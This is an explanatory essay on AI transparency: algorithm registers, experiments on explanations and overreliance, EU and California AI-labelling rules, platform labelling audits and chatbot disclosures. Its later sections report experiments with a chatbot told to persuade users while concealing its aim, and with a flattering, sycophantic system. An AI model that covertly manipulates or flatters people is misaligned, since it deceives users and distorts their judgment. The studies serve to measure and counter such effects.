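Some governments publish algorithm registers, which list the automated systems they use. The Dutch interior ministry says its national register is for citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisors. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined how different readers understood one Dutch city's register. It focused on the entry for Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on whether someone is eligible.

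Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman and two for civil society organisations. In workshops, six of them added what they thought was missing to a diagram of Avola and its oversight. The civil society staff asked what type of algorithm it was, whether the risk assessments applied to the current version, and what happened after someone reported an error. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve such systems. The ombudsman's staff added least. They cared more about what happened to citizens than about how the system worked, and one of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

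The register recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights, but did not include the assessment. The researchers obtained it and found that the city did not measure how often Avola was wrong, having written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. A benefit claimant who saw only the register would have had no reason to suspect this. People can request such documents under freedom of information law, but the civil society staff expected most requests to come from experts, such as journalists, academics, ombudsmen and organisations like their own.

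Cities could therefore write registers mainly for these intermediaries. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors found in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform, and some critics in government and universities have proposed focusing on watchdogs. An ombudsman could use error rates and full assessments that would mean little to most claimants, and could act for many claimants at once. But claimants would then depend on the ombudsman taking an interest. No claimants or journalists took part in this study, so it can't show what they would think of the register.

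Britain has tried to serve different publics with a single template for its algorithm register. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), the register began in 2021 as a voluntary scheme with two tiers, the first of which gave a short, high-level description for the public. The government has since moved towards publishing both tiers in full, though its reasons are unclear. Full publication gives expert readers more information, but its value still depends on whether citizens, the media and civil society can use it.

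### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort overseas applications for temporary resident (visitor) visas by complexity. The system also automatically finds some applicants eligible, but only officers can refuse an application, and they make the final decision on every one. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents about this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

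The department had seemed fairly open, publishing an impact assessment with 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards, along with a review by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers praised the department for using a decision tree, a readable model that sorts cases through simple tests. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. However, only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer. The assessment gave little detail about which factors the model used, and many supporting documents were not public.

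Das and colleagues collected 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration, of which only about 160 were on topics specific to these visas. In those discussions, applicants tried to work out the rules by comparing cases. One person wrote about a friend who had applied for a visa to change planes in Canada. His refusal letter cited insufficient assets, although he had reported having C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours. "Is this not enough?" the person asked. Other users told applicants to include proof of property or a letter from an employer, and some wondered whether already having a US visa would speed things up. Applicants also compared waiting times, because they did not trust the official estimates to predict their own.

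So neither a readable model nor published documents gave these people the criteria they were looking for. A better explanation of the algorithm would not have helped the man with the stopover much, because it was an officer who had refused him. He needed the officer's reasons and some idea of how much money was enough. The algorithm probably has more effect on how long people wait, since applications it doesn't treat as routine take more of an officer's time.

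The department and the applicants also judged the effects of delay differently. The official assessment rated the system as having little or no impact on people's rights and freedoms. One applicant was trying to bring her parents to Canada before she gave birth, so a late visa would have been little better than a refusal.

The posts are limited evidence. People who write on Reddit don't represent all applicants, and it is unclear whether these posters had read the official documents or whether the algorithm had sorted their applications. But the posts do show people trying to meet criteria they could only guess at.

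Officials might reasonably worry that publishing exact thresholds would help people game them, but keeping them secret has a similar risk. Das and colleagues point out that applicants who guess at the criteria may tailor or misstate their applications to fit, which gives officers more to verify and can delay later applicants. Advice shared among applicants also works best for ordinary cases, because people in unusual circumstances find few others in the same position.

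## What people do with an explanation

The visa applicants on Reddit wanted reasons for refusals, and people surveyed about AI say explanations are important, but this doesn't show that an explanation would help them. Researchers have measured at least four effects of explanations, and one can occur without the others.

People given an explanation may feel informed, meaning they believe they know why a system gave its output. They may actually understand the system, which researchers can test by asking them to predict its output in a new case. They may trust it, meaning they expect it to help them. And they may rely on it appropriately, accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Only appropriate reliance directly prevents bad decisions. People can also overrely on a system by accepting wrong advice, or underrely on it by rejecting advice that is right.

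### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

A hypothetical loan officer decides 100 applications with the help of a system that recommends the right decision in 70 cases and the wrong one in 30. The invented figures below show what might happen if the bank added explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 70) | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 30) | 10 | 20 |
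| All recommendations followed (of 100) | 70 | 85 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 80 | 75 |

With explanations, the officer follows 15 more recommendations, and she would probably say she trusts the system more. But ten of those 15 recommendations are wrong, so she makes five fewer correct decisions overall.

If the officer kept following right and wrong recommendations at these rates, explanations would improve her decisions overall as long as the system was right more than about 82% of the time. She would still accept twice as many of its mistakes as she would without explanations, and the applicants affected by those mistakes would be worse off.

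### Readable models and overlooked mistakes

An early series of experiments suggested that people who can see how a model works notice its mistakes less easily. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four online experiments to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. In the first experiment, everyone who had the model saw the same New York apartments and the same predicted prices. Some also saw the model's formula, which added a fixed amount for each bathroom, square foot and so on, while others saw only its output. The model used either two features of an apartment or eight.

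Participants who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's prices, so in that sense they understood it. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who were given an eight-feature black box. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model's price.

The last apartment tested whether people would catch a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model, which added $350,000 per bathroom, priced it far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. On another odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with the model's help did worse than people without it, and those who saw the formula did worst. Both results held in a repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

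Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the strange combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for them. The formula did little harm once something else had drawn attention to the problem, but it gave people no clear advantage either.

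### Explanations that persuade

Later experiments have used much richer explanations. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025; XAI stands for explainable AI), 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants made a decision, then saw the system's prediction and could change their minds. The system was right 70% of the time.

One group got no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, a counterfactual and a tool for trying out changes to the applicant's details. Others got the same explanations through a chat, where they either chose from set questions or typed their own to an assistant built on GPT-4. The table leaves out a variant of the set-question chat, which gave broadly similar results.

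| | No explanations | Dashboard | Chat with set questions | Chat with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Kept a right first decision when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Switched from a wrong first decision when the system was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Final decision was right | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Average time spent | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

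The explanations seem to have helped some people correct mistakes, but they also led many to abandon correct decisions. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who could question GPT-4 were about as accurate as people who got no explanations, but they spent almost three times as long.

The GPT-4 group also understood the system least of those given explanations. In the study by He and colleagues, participants named the three factors they thought mattered most, and the GPT-4 group's answers matched SHAP's ranking significantly less well than those of the others with explanations. This is an imperfect test because SHAP can itself mislead. According to the abstract, the chat can give people a better understanding than the dashboard, but the researchers found no significant difference between the dashboard and the set-question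 chats on their own test. People with the dashboard or a set-question chat did feel that they understood the system better, rating it as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did.

He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something complicated better than they do. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure the illusion directly. Each participant saw only three wrong predictions, so the percentages for those cases are rough.

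Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer without being asked. Readers treat these details as an explanation, although the details are given to support the answer and may not describe how the model reached it. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such details on 308 people. Each participant used an invented chatbot called Theta to help answer eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Theta was right on four of them, but participants did not know this. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

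| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, and made people feel equally well informed by either. When asked on a seven-point scale whether Theta had justified its answer well, participants rated explained answers 5.5 on average, whether the answers were right or wrong, and answers without an explanation less than 3. With an explanation, the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% when Theta was right, and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

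Even so, explanations slightly raised the overall share of right answers, because they helped more when Theta was right than they hurt when it was wrong. For a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten, the gain could be much larger. That is an argument for explanations, though the exact figures may not carry over to other questions, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, and participants found Theta's wrong answers more plausible than its right ones.

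### Why trust is a poor measure

Many studies of explanations only ask participants how much they trust the system. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means that about 4% of the differences in trust (0.2 squared) go along with differences in explainability. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the thresholds they cite.

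The correlation also varied a lot between studies, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences between them rather than chance. The true correlations have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.095, which implies that most lie between roughly 0 and 0.4. In some settings, then, explanations are probably almost unrelated to trust.

Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations protect anyone. The loan officer in the first table trusted the system more and made worse decisions. If a study had measured only her trust, the explanations would have looked successful. A good explanation of a bad system should reduce trust in it. If the Robodebt letters had explained averaging clearly, recipients should have trusted their bills less. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and suggest that designers work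 on trustworthiness.

Too little trust also leads to bad decisions. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason gave doctors a simulated assistant that suggested diagnoses for invented patients. After each case the doctors learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant out of 10. When they initially disagreed with the assistant and their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower.

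Srinivasan and Thomason then tried showing an explanation in favour of the assistant's advice only when the user's trust was 4 or below. They tested this on doctors and on lay people answering science questions. At moments of low trust, it cut underreliance by 13 to 31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10 to 19%. Showing the same kind of explanation every time did not bring a similar improvement, and it made the doctors less accurate. When trust was very high, showing reasons the advice might be wrong worked better, reducing overreliance by 10 to 23%. A forced ten-second pause with no explanation also helped at those moments, so some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down.

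These experiments were small, with 20 doctors or 30 lay people in each group, but they suggest why explanations so often increase overreliance. An explanation that gives only reasons to accept the advice makes people more likely to accept it, which helps when they are too sceptical and hurts when they are already too trusting. But a bank would find it hard to copy the method. The researchers asked participants about their trust after every case, and their attempts to infer it from behaviour were not accurate enough. They also told participants the right answer each time, whereas a loan officer never learns whether someone she refused would have repaid.

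### When people can check cheaply

An explanation can also help people test an AI's advice, rather than just giving them reasons to accept it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit, rather than following it blindly. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

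The drawn route made no difference to overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to effort, since checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a huge maze but saves little work in a small one. Other experiments in the series supported this account. Explanations that were easy to use reduced overreliance more than harder ones, such as a written list of turns, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them more money.

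The same reasoning applies to the loan officer. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong and each takes ten minutes to check, she spends an average of 200 minutes for every error she finds. An explanation that cuts each check to one minute reduces that to 20. But if the system improves until only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, finding an error takes 200 minutes again, even with the explanation. People may therefore have less reason to check as systems get better, although each remaining error does just as much harm to the person affected.

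Taken together, most of these results suggest that an explanation protects people from wrong advice when the error is visible in the explanation, when people can find it with much less effort than doing the task themselves, and when they have a reason to look. With the formula for apartment prices, finding the error took too much effort until a message pointed to the odd layout. The loan explanations probably failed because they didn't make errors visible. A list of influential factors looks much the same whether or not the applicant will repay.

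Two other results from Kim and colleagues support this account. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Sources also helped. Participants answered correctly 60% of the time when they clicked on at least one link, compared with 49% when they had links but didn't click any.

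Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, since the contradictions arose by chance on particular questions and people chose whether to click. People who clicked to check a source spent about twice as long on a question, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked. Theta's sources were also real and mostly accurate, which readers of an actual chatbot can't assume.

In the earlier example of the bank's coding error, a letter showing the wrong income figure would meet the condition, but one that gave only "low income" would not. An unfaithful explanation may not meet it, because it may contain no sign of the real fault.

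Giving people a reason to check may be the hardest part to arrange. In the maze experiment with bonuses, the people who checked also earned the bonuses, whereas at a bank the officer checks and the applicant benefits. Officers may ignore even a good explanation unless the bank gives them time to check and rewards them for finding errors.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reports mixed results across 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior. Seven showed a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Several of the methods that helped made people think for themselves, such as by requiring effort before they could accept the advice. Explanations listing influential factors or similar past cases had no effect.

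### When the fault is in the data

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime is likely, to guide police patrols. Critics argue that it learns from records of where police made arrests, directs more officers to the same places, and then learns from the arrests they make. A faithful explanation of a forecast might list "historical crime data, 60%". A police officer couldn't tell from this that the records are skewed, and can't check them against crimes that nobody recorded.

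*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of such forecasts on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people. In each of eight rounds, participants chose one of several places to patrol, saw an AI assistant's choice, and then made a final decision. The assistant explained its choice in text, in pictures, in both or not at all.

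No kind of explanation made people better at telling when to follow the assistant. Officers who got both text and pictures reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. This is weak evidence, because the 12 officers were spread over four groups. On average, officers chose the right place in about four of the eight rounds and lay people in about three. The researchers had assigned the right answers themselves, so the explanations may have contained little that could help anyone find them.

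The title comes from one answer in the officers' study and does not describe the participants in general. Most officers began with a favourable view of predictive policing. About 23% of the lay participants doubted the assistant was effective, but some of them wanted more transparency. Twelve lay participants said they accepted the assistant's choice when an explanation was hard to follow, as the maze experiments would predict.

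The doubt in the title is still reasonable, because an explanation cannot remove a bias from the data, and a clear, detailed one may lead a user to trust the forecast more than she should. But a campaigner who knows how police have treated a neighbourhood might recognise the bias from the words "historical crime data". She would then trust the system less, and a study that aimed to increase trust would count this as a failure.

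### From paid participants to people with something to lose

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and seven used a simulated AI system. Participants in such experiments usually have little at stake. Most people in the maze experiments earned $4 for 20 minutes. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study earned $2, plus 10 cents for each fictional patient they diagnosed correctly.

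Participants could reject advice by clicking on another answer, but someone who has lost a benefit or a job must persuade somebody else to change the decision. Her closest equivalent to overreliance would be accepting a wrong decision because the letter sounds reasonable. The fall in follow-up questions in the Theta experiment suggests that this could happen. But someone who can't pay her rent has a much stronger reason to persist than participants had to keep asking about the population of Brazil.

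She also knows things that no participant knew, such as how many hours she worked and what she told the agency. Experiments with strangers' loan files may therefore underestimate how well affected people can spot errors. But she may be ill, frightened or short of time, and many people with Robodebt bills no longer had the payslips they needed. None of the experiments described here followed anyone after a real loss, so they can't show which of these differences matters most.

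Experiments may make the staff who use AI systems look more careful than they are at work. In 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's advice. In the experiments on apartment prices, making an estimate first seemed to help people notice the model's mistakes. A busy caseworker, by contrast, may see the score on the screen as soon as they open a file, before making their own judgment.

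A benefits agency could learn more by testing explanations in its own letters. It could send people different versions at random, have independent reviewers check a sample of the decisions, and count how many wrong decisions people got overturned with each version.

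## Notices and labels that say AI is involved

Many explanations fail because people lack the time or skill to use them. The simplest disclosures take much less of both, because they only tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, or that one made the picture, recording or text in front of them. The European Union and California now have laws that require such disclosures.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list many purposes for AI notices and labels, which can be grouped by the four harms they address. The first is deception, as when a customer believes the chatbot answering her is a human employee. The second is misplaced trust, which includes accepting bad advice and giving in to manipulation. Third, people may take a realistic fake image as evidence that something happened. Fourth, some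 users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, sometimes to the point of withdrawing from other people.

A label corrects only one mistake, a false belief about whether AI was involved. It can't do much to prevent a harm that would continue after the person learned the truth.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use the systems professionally.

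| Who must act | What people must be able to learn | Form | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot or other interactive system | They are dealing with AI | Clear notice by the start of the interaction | The fact is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | AI made or altered the content | Mark that software can read | Standard editing, such as spelling correction |
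| Deployer of a system that infers emotions or sorts people by physical traits | The system is operating | Notice to the people exposed to it | None beyond crime-fighting |
| Deployer that makes a deepfake | The content is artificial | Label that people can see or hear | Lighter duty for evident art, fiction and satire |
| Deployer that publishes AI text on matters of public interest | The text is artificial | Label that people can see or hear | A human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

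Each duty also has an exception for systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself.

A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague one such as "Services on this website use AI". The Commission reads the exception for obvious cases narrowly. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a help-desk chatbot whose replies users might take for a human's.

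The legal definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It covers realistic images, audio and video that would falsely appear authentic or truthful, and the guidelines include depictions of people and events that could plausibly exist. A convincing picture of a flood that never happened would usually count, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

These rules leave a large gap for private individuals. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and spreads it on social media, unless they regularly earn money from doing so. Article 50 also does not require platforms to label deepfakes if they only carry them for other people.

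The only grace period was for machine-readable marks, which systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but put off formal adoption until all the translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

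### California's hidden labels

The California AI Transparency Act started to apply on the same day as Article 50. Lawmakers had delayed it from 1 January 2026 to match the EU's date, according to the National Law Review. Developers of large generative systems initially had to let users put a visible label on images, video and audio. On 30 September 2026, less than two months later, the state enacted SB 1000, which removed that requirement with immediate effect (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

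Developers must still embed a hidden label where this is technically feasible. Under the text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the label records the developer, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Developers must also offer the public a free tool for reading it.

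SB 1000 extended these duties to small developers by dropping a threshold of one million monthly users. The act doesn't require labels on text or on minor edits such as cropping. It exempts services that offer only video games not made by their users. Until 2029, it also exempts systems designed mainly to assist disabled people. Most violations carry a penalty of $5,000 for each day they last.

The legislature found that visible and hidden labels damage trust when they contradict each other, which may be why it dropped the visible one. But someone scrolling past a picture won't see the hidden label's information unless she runs the tool or the platform displays it. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) summarises an earlier amendment that requires large platforms to detect such data and show it to users. California's approach therefore depends heavily on platforms, and so does the EU's, because it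 exempts private individuals.

### How often platforms label fakes

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited labelling on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They collected 10,722 posts using search terms related to AI and to risks such as election interference, and experts examined 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that the experts identified in these risky contexts. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

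The researchers also made content with ten popular AI tools and uploaded it. The files carried standard machine-readable signals of AI origin, yet the platforms labelled only 61% of the files and commonly stripped out the signals after upload. So better marking by AI developers won't be enough on its own. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms, lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one way to reduce serious risks to society, but doesn't directly require them.

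Labelling seems to be improving. All four platforms now apply some labels automatically, whereas in earlier audits most labels came from the people who posted the content. In another 2026 study, which used content from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models, Instagram labelled 14% of the uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube roughly half. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 61%, because the two studies used different tools and platforms.

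### What labels do to belief and sharing

Readers tend to treat a label about origin as a warning about accuracy. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened whether the headline was true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written it. The experimenters suspected readers took the label to mean AI had written everything without supervision.

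Many such experiments rely on volunteers, who may differ from the wider public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) instead used a random sample of UK adults. Half saw a text labelled as AI-generated, and the other half saw the same text without a label. The label again lowered perceived accuracy, but its other effects were limited.

Labels on images create a similar problem. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises a study in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, as lawmakers hope. But the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with such images, and more inclined to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. A genuine photograph of an old flood would not need an AI label, even if its caption said the flood happened in another town last week.

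Labelling only some AI content may lead people to trust the unlabelled content more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on credibility warnings showing that items without a warning gain credibility when other items carry one. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, and it persisted even when they explained the labelling policy to participants.

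When a platform labels some fakes, it is reasonable to trust unlabelled pictures slightly more. Suppose a feed has 1,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, and the platform labels 33 of the fakes and none of the real pictures. Of the 967 unlabelled pictures, 67 are fake, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is fake falls from 10% to about 7%. But viewers would be wrong to assume that somebody had checked the unlabelled pictures. The remaining fakes may also be the more dangerous ones, if people who intend to deceive take more trouble to remove the marks that identify AI images.

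A label's effect on sharing seems to depend on its content. Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it could mislead. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label giving only the AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post. Warnings about harm, with or without the AI origin, were better suited to discouraging sharing.

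This favours warnings about harm, but only on misleading posts. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) notes that all the images in that experiment were AI-generated and misleading, so it could not show how the labels would affect accurate posts. A harm label also requires someone to judge whether a post misleads, whereas a platform can apply an origin label by reading a hidden mark. The wording of a label can blur the difference between the two kinds. In another experiment, people took "AI generated" to describe origin, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone had set out to mislead them.

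### When honesty costs trust

Disclosing the use of AI often lowers trust in the person who discloses it. The best evidence comes from 13 preregistered experiments by Schilke and Reimann, who fixed their analysis plans in advance and tested more than 3,000 people. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that disclosure lowered trust whether or not participants already suspected AI was involved. It did so by making the use of AI seem less legitimate. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that the loss was smaller among people with a favourable view of AI.

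AI labels can lower trust even when the content is identical, so worse quality doesn't always justify the loss. In one experiment, 565 people rated the same paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the caption attributed them to AI. But when researchers presented human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of AI, readers trusted them less only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

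A small business that labels its AI-written newsletter may therefore look worse than a competitor that says nothing. A legal duty to label removes this disadvantage only if the competitor also obeys it. Social media users have a similar reason not to label AI content, since some studies find that labelled posts get less engagement.

Extra information can soften the effect. *Unspectacular Feed* cites work by Li and Lu in which readers responded more favourably to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had used them to save money or gave only a simple disclaimer. Even so, readers trusted an organisation less when it used generated images than when it used photographs.

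### Telling people that a chatbot is a chatbot

The most direct test of a notice like the one in Article 50 took place a week before the law applied. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after.

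One group received no disclosure. A second group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label in the EU's design before the chat and a banner throughout the chat. A third group saw the label, the banner and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
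| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards. But 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no new information.

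The notice still has some value. If 1% of users mistake a chatbot for a person, that is half a million people on a service with 50 million users, and a line of text is an easy way to correct them. People may also be much less sure whether they are dealing with an AI on a phone call or in an email than they were in this experiment. But learning the truth may not make them harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

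Revealing the chatbot's purpose roughly halved its influence, and the estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies. Participants who saw the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Some of the effect may have come from learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim. If so, disclosure by an honest campaign would reduce influence less. Campaigns could also misstate their purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

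Weaker persuasion isn't always better. If a health service used a chatbot to argue accurately for vaccination, the same disclosure could make people discount good evidence. Participants who saw the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, but the experiment did not test whether their final opinions were better founded.

Telling people about a chatbot's faults seems to achieve less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three notices on a system that flatters its users. A basic AI notice did not significantly change any of the measured perceptions. A warning about flattery lowered moral trust in the system by 0.18 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that would put the average warned user at about the 43rd percentile of users who saw no warning. But the system influenced people almost as much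 with the warning as without it.

The two experiments may differ because people who are told about a chatbot's bias can correct for some biases more easily than others. Someone who knows that a chatbot will argue for a certain tax can discount its arguments. A flattering chatbot agrees with whatever its user already thinks, so the user would have to doubt her own opinion to correct for the flattery.

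### Reminders in companion chatbots

Some people use chatbots as friends, partners or counsellors, and lawmakers worry that these users will forget a notice shown only at the start. New York and California require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. California's law, SB 243, dates from October 2025, and Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) describes its purpose as protecting children. The European Commission's guidelines say that one prominent notice is usually enough, but that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions and for systems that talk with children or other vulnerable people.

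Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may not work and could do harm. Their argument, set out in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, starts from evidence that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Since confiding strengthens attachment, a reminder could deepen the dependence it is supposed to prevent. It could also encourage people to reveal secrets that, as WUWM (2026) notes, lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

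They also fear that reminders will distress isolated people. Someone whose only source of support is a chatbot may feel lonelier each time she reads that it isn't a person. They warn that in the most extreme cases, a reminder that the companion doesn't exist in this reality could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

Newer research fits parts of this argument. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a participant who reflected, while describing personal difficulties to a companion chatbot, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examined posts about teenagers' use of companions. In one, the writer praised the chatbot as a friend and therapist that never asked for anything in return. Someone with that view values the chatbot partly because it isn't human, so a reminder that it's an AI would hardly put them off.

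But neither finding shows what a reminder does. The sad participant already knew that the companion was an AI, and might have felt no worse for seeing a banner. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo wrote an opinion paper, in which they accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts and call for research on when to send or pause them. The chatbot experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gives a little indirect evidence. The label and permanent banner left people's warmth towards the chatbot practically unchanged, so they didn't seem to upset anyone. However, participants had a short conversation about policy, not a relationship lasting months.

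Reminders are easier to justify when they correct a belief about what the chatbot can do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* distinguishes emotional dependence from therapeutic misconception, in which a user overestimates a chatbot's ability to provide therapy because it seems caring. A user can know that she is talking to software and still expect it to get help in an emergency. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) recommends stating explicitly that a chatbot has no feelings and cannot replace human care. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders that the system is AI and has clear limits, and for chatbots to direct users who show signs of crisis to human support.

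This case is stronger for young children, who may not understand at first what a chatbot is. For a lonely adult who does understand, a message such as "this service cannot call for help, but here is a number that can" seems more useful than another reminder that the companion isn't real. It gives her something to do without dismissing the one relationship she has. Companies could test both messages, with careful safeguards, by randomly varying the wording and measuring users' distress and contact with other people.

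### Harms that continue once people know

Notices work best against deception about whether AI is involved, because the deception ends when the person learns the truth. But a notice works only if the person responsible for giving it obeys the law. A criminal who clones a daughter's voice to ask her parents for money won't tell them the voice is AI-generated.

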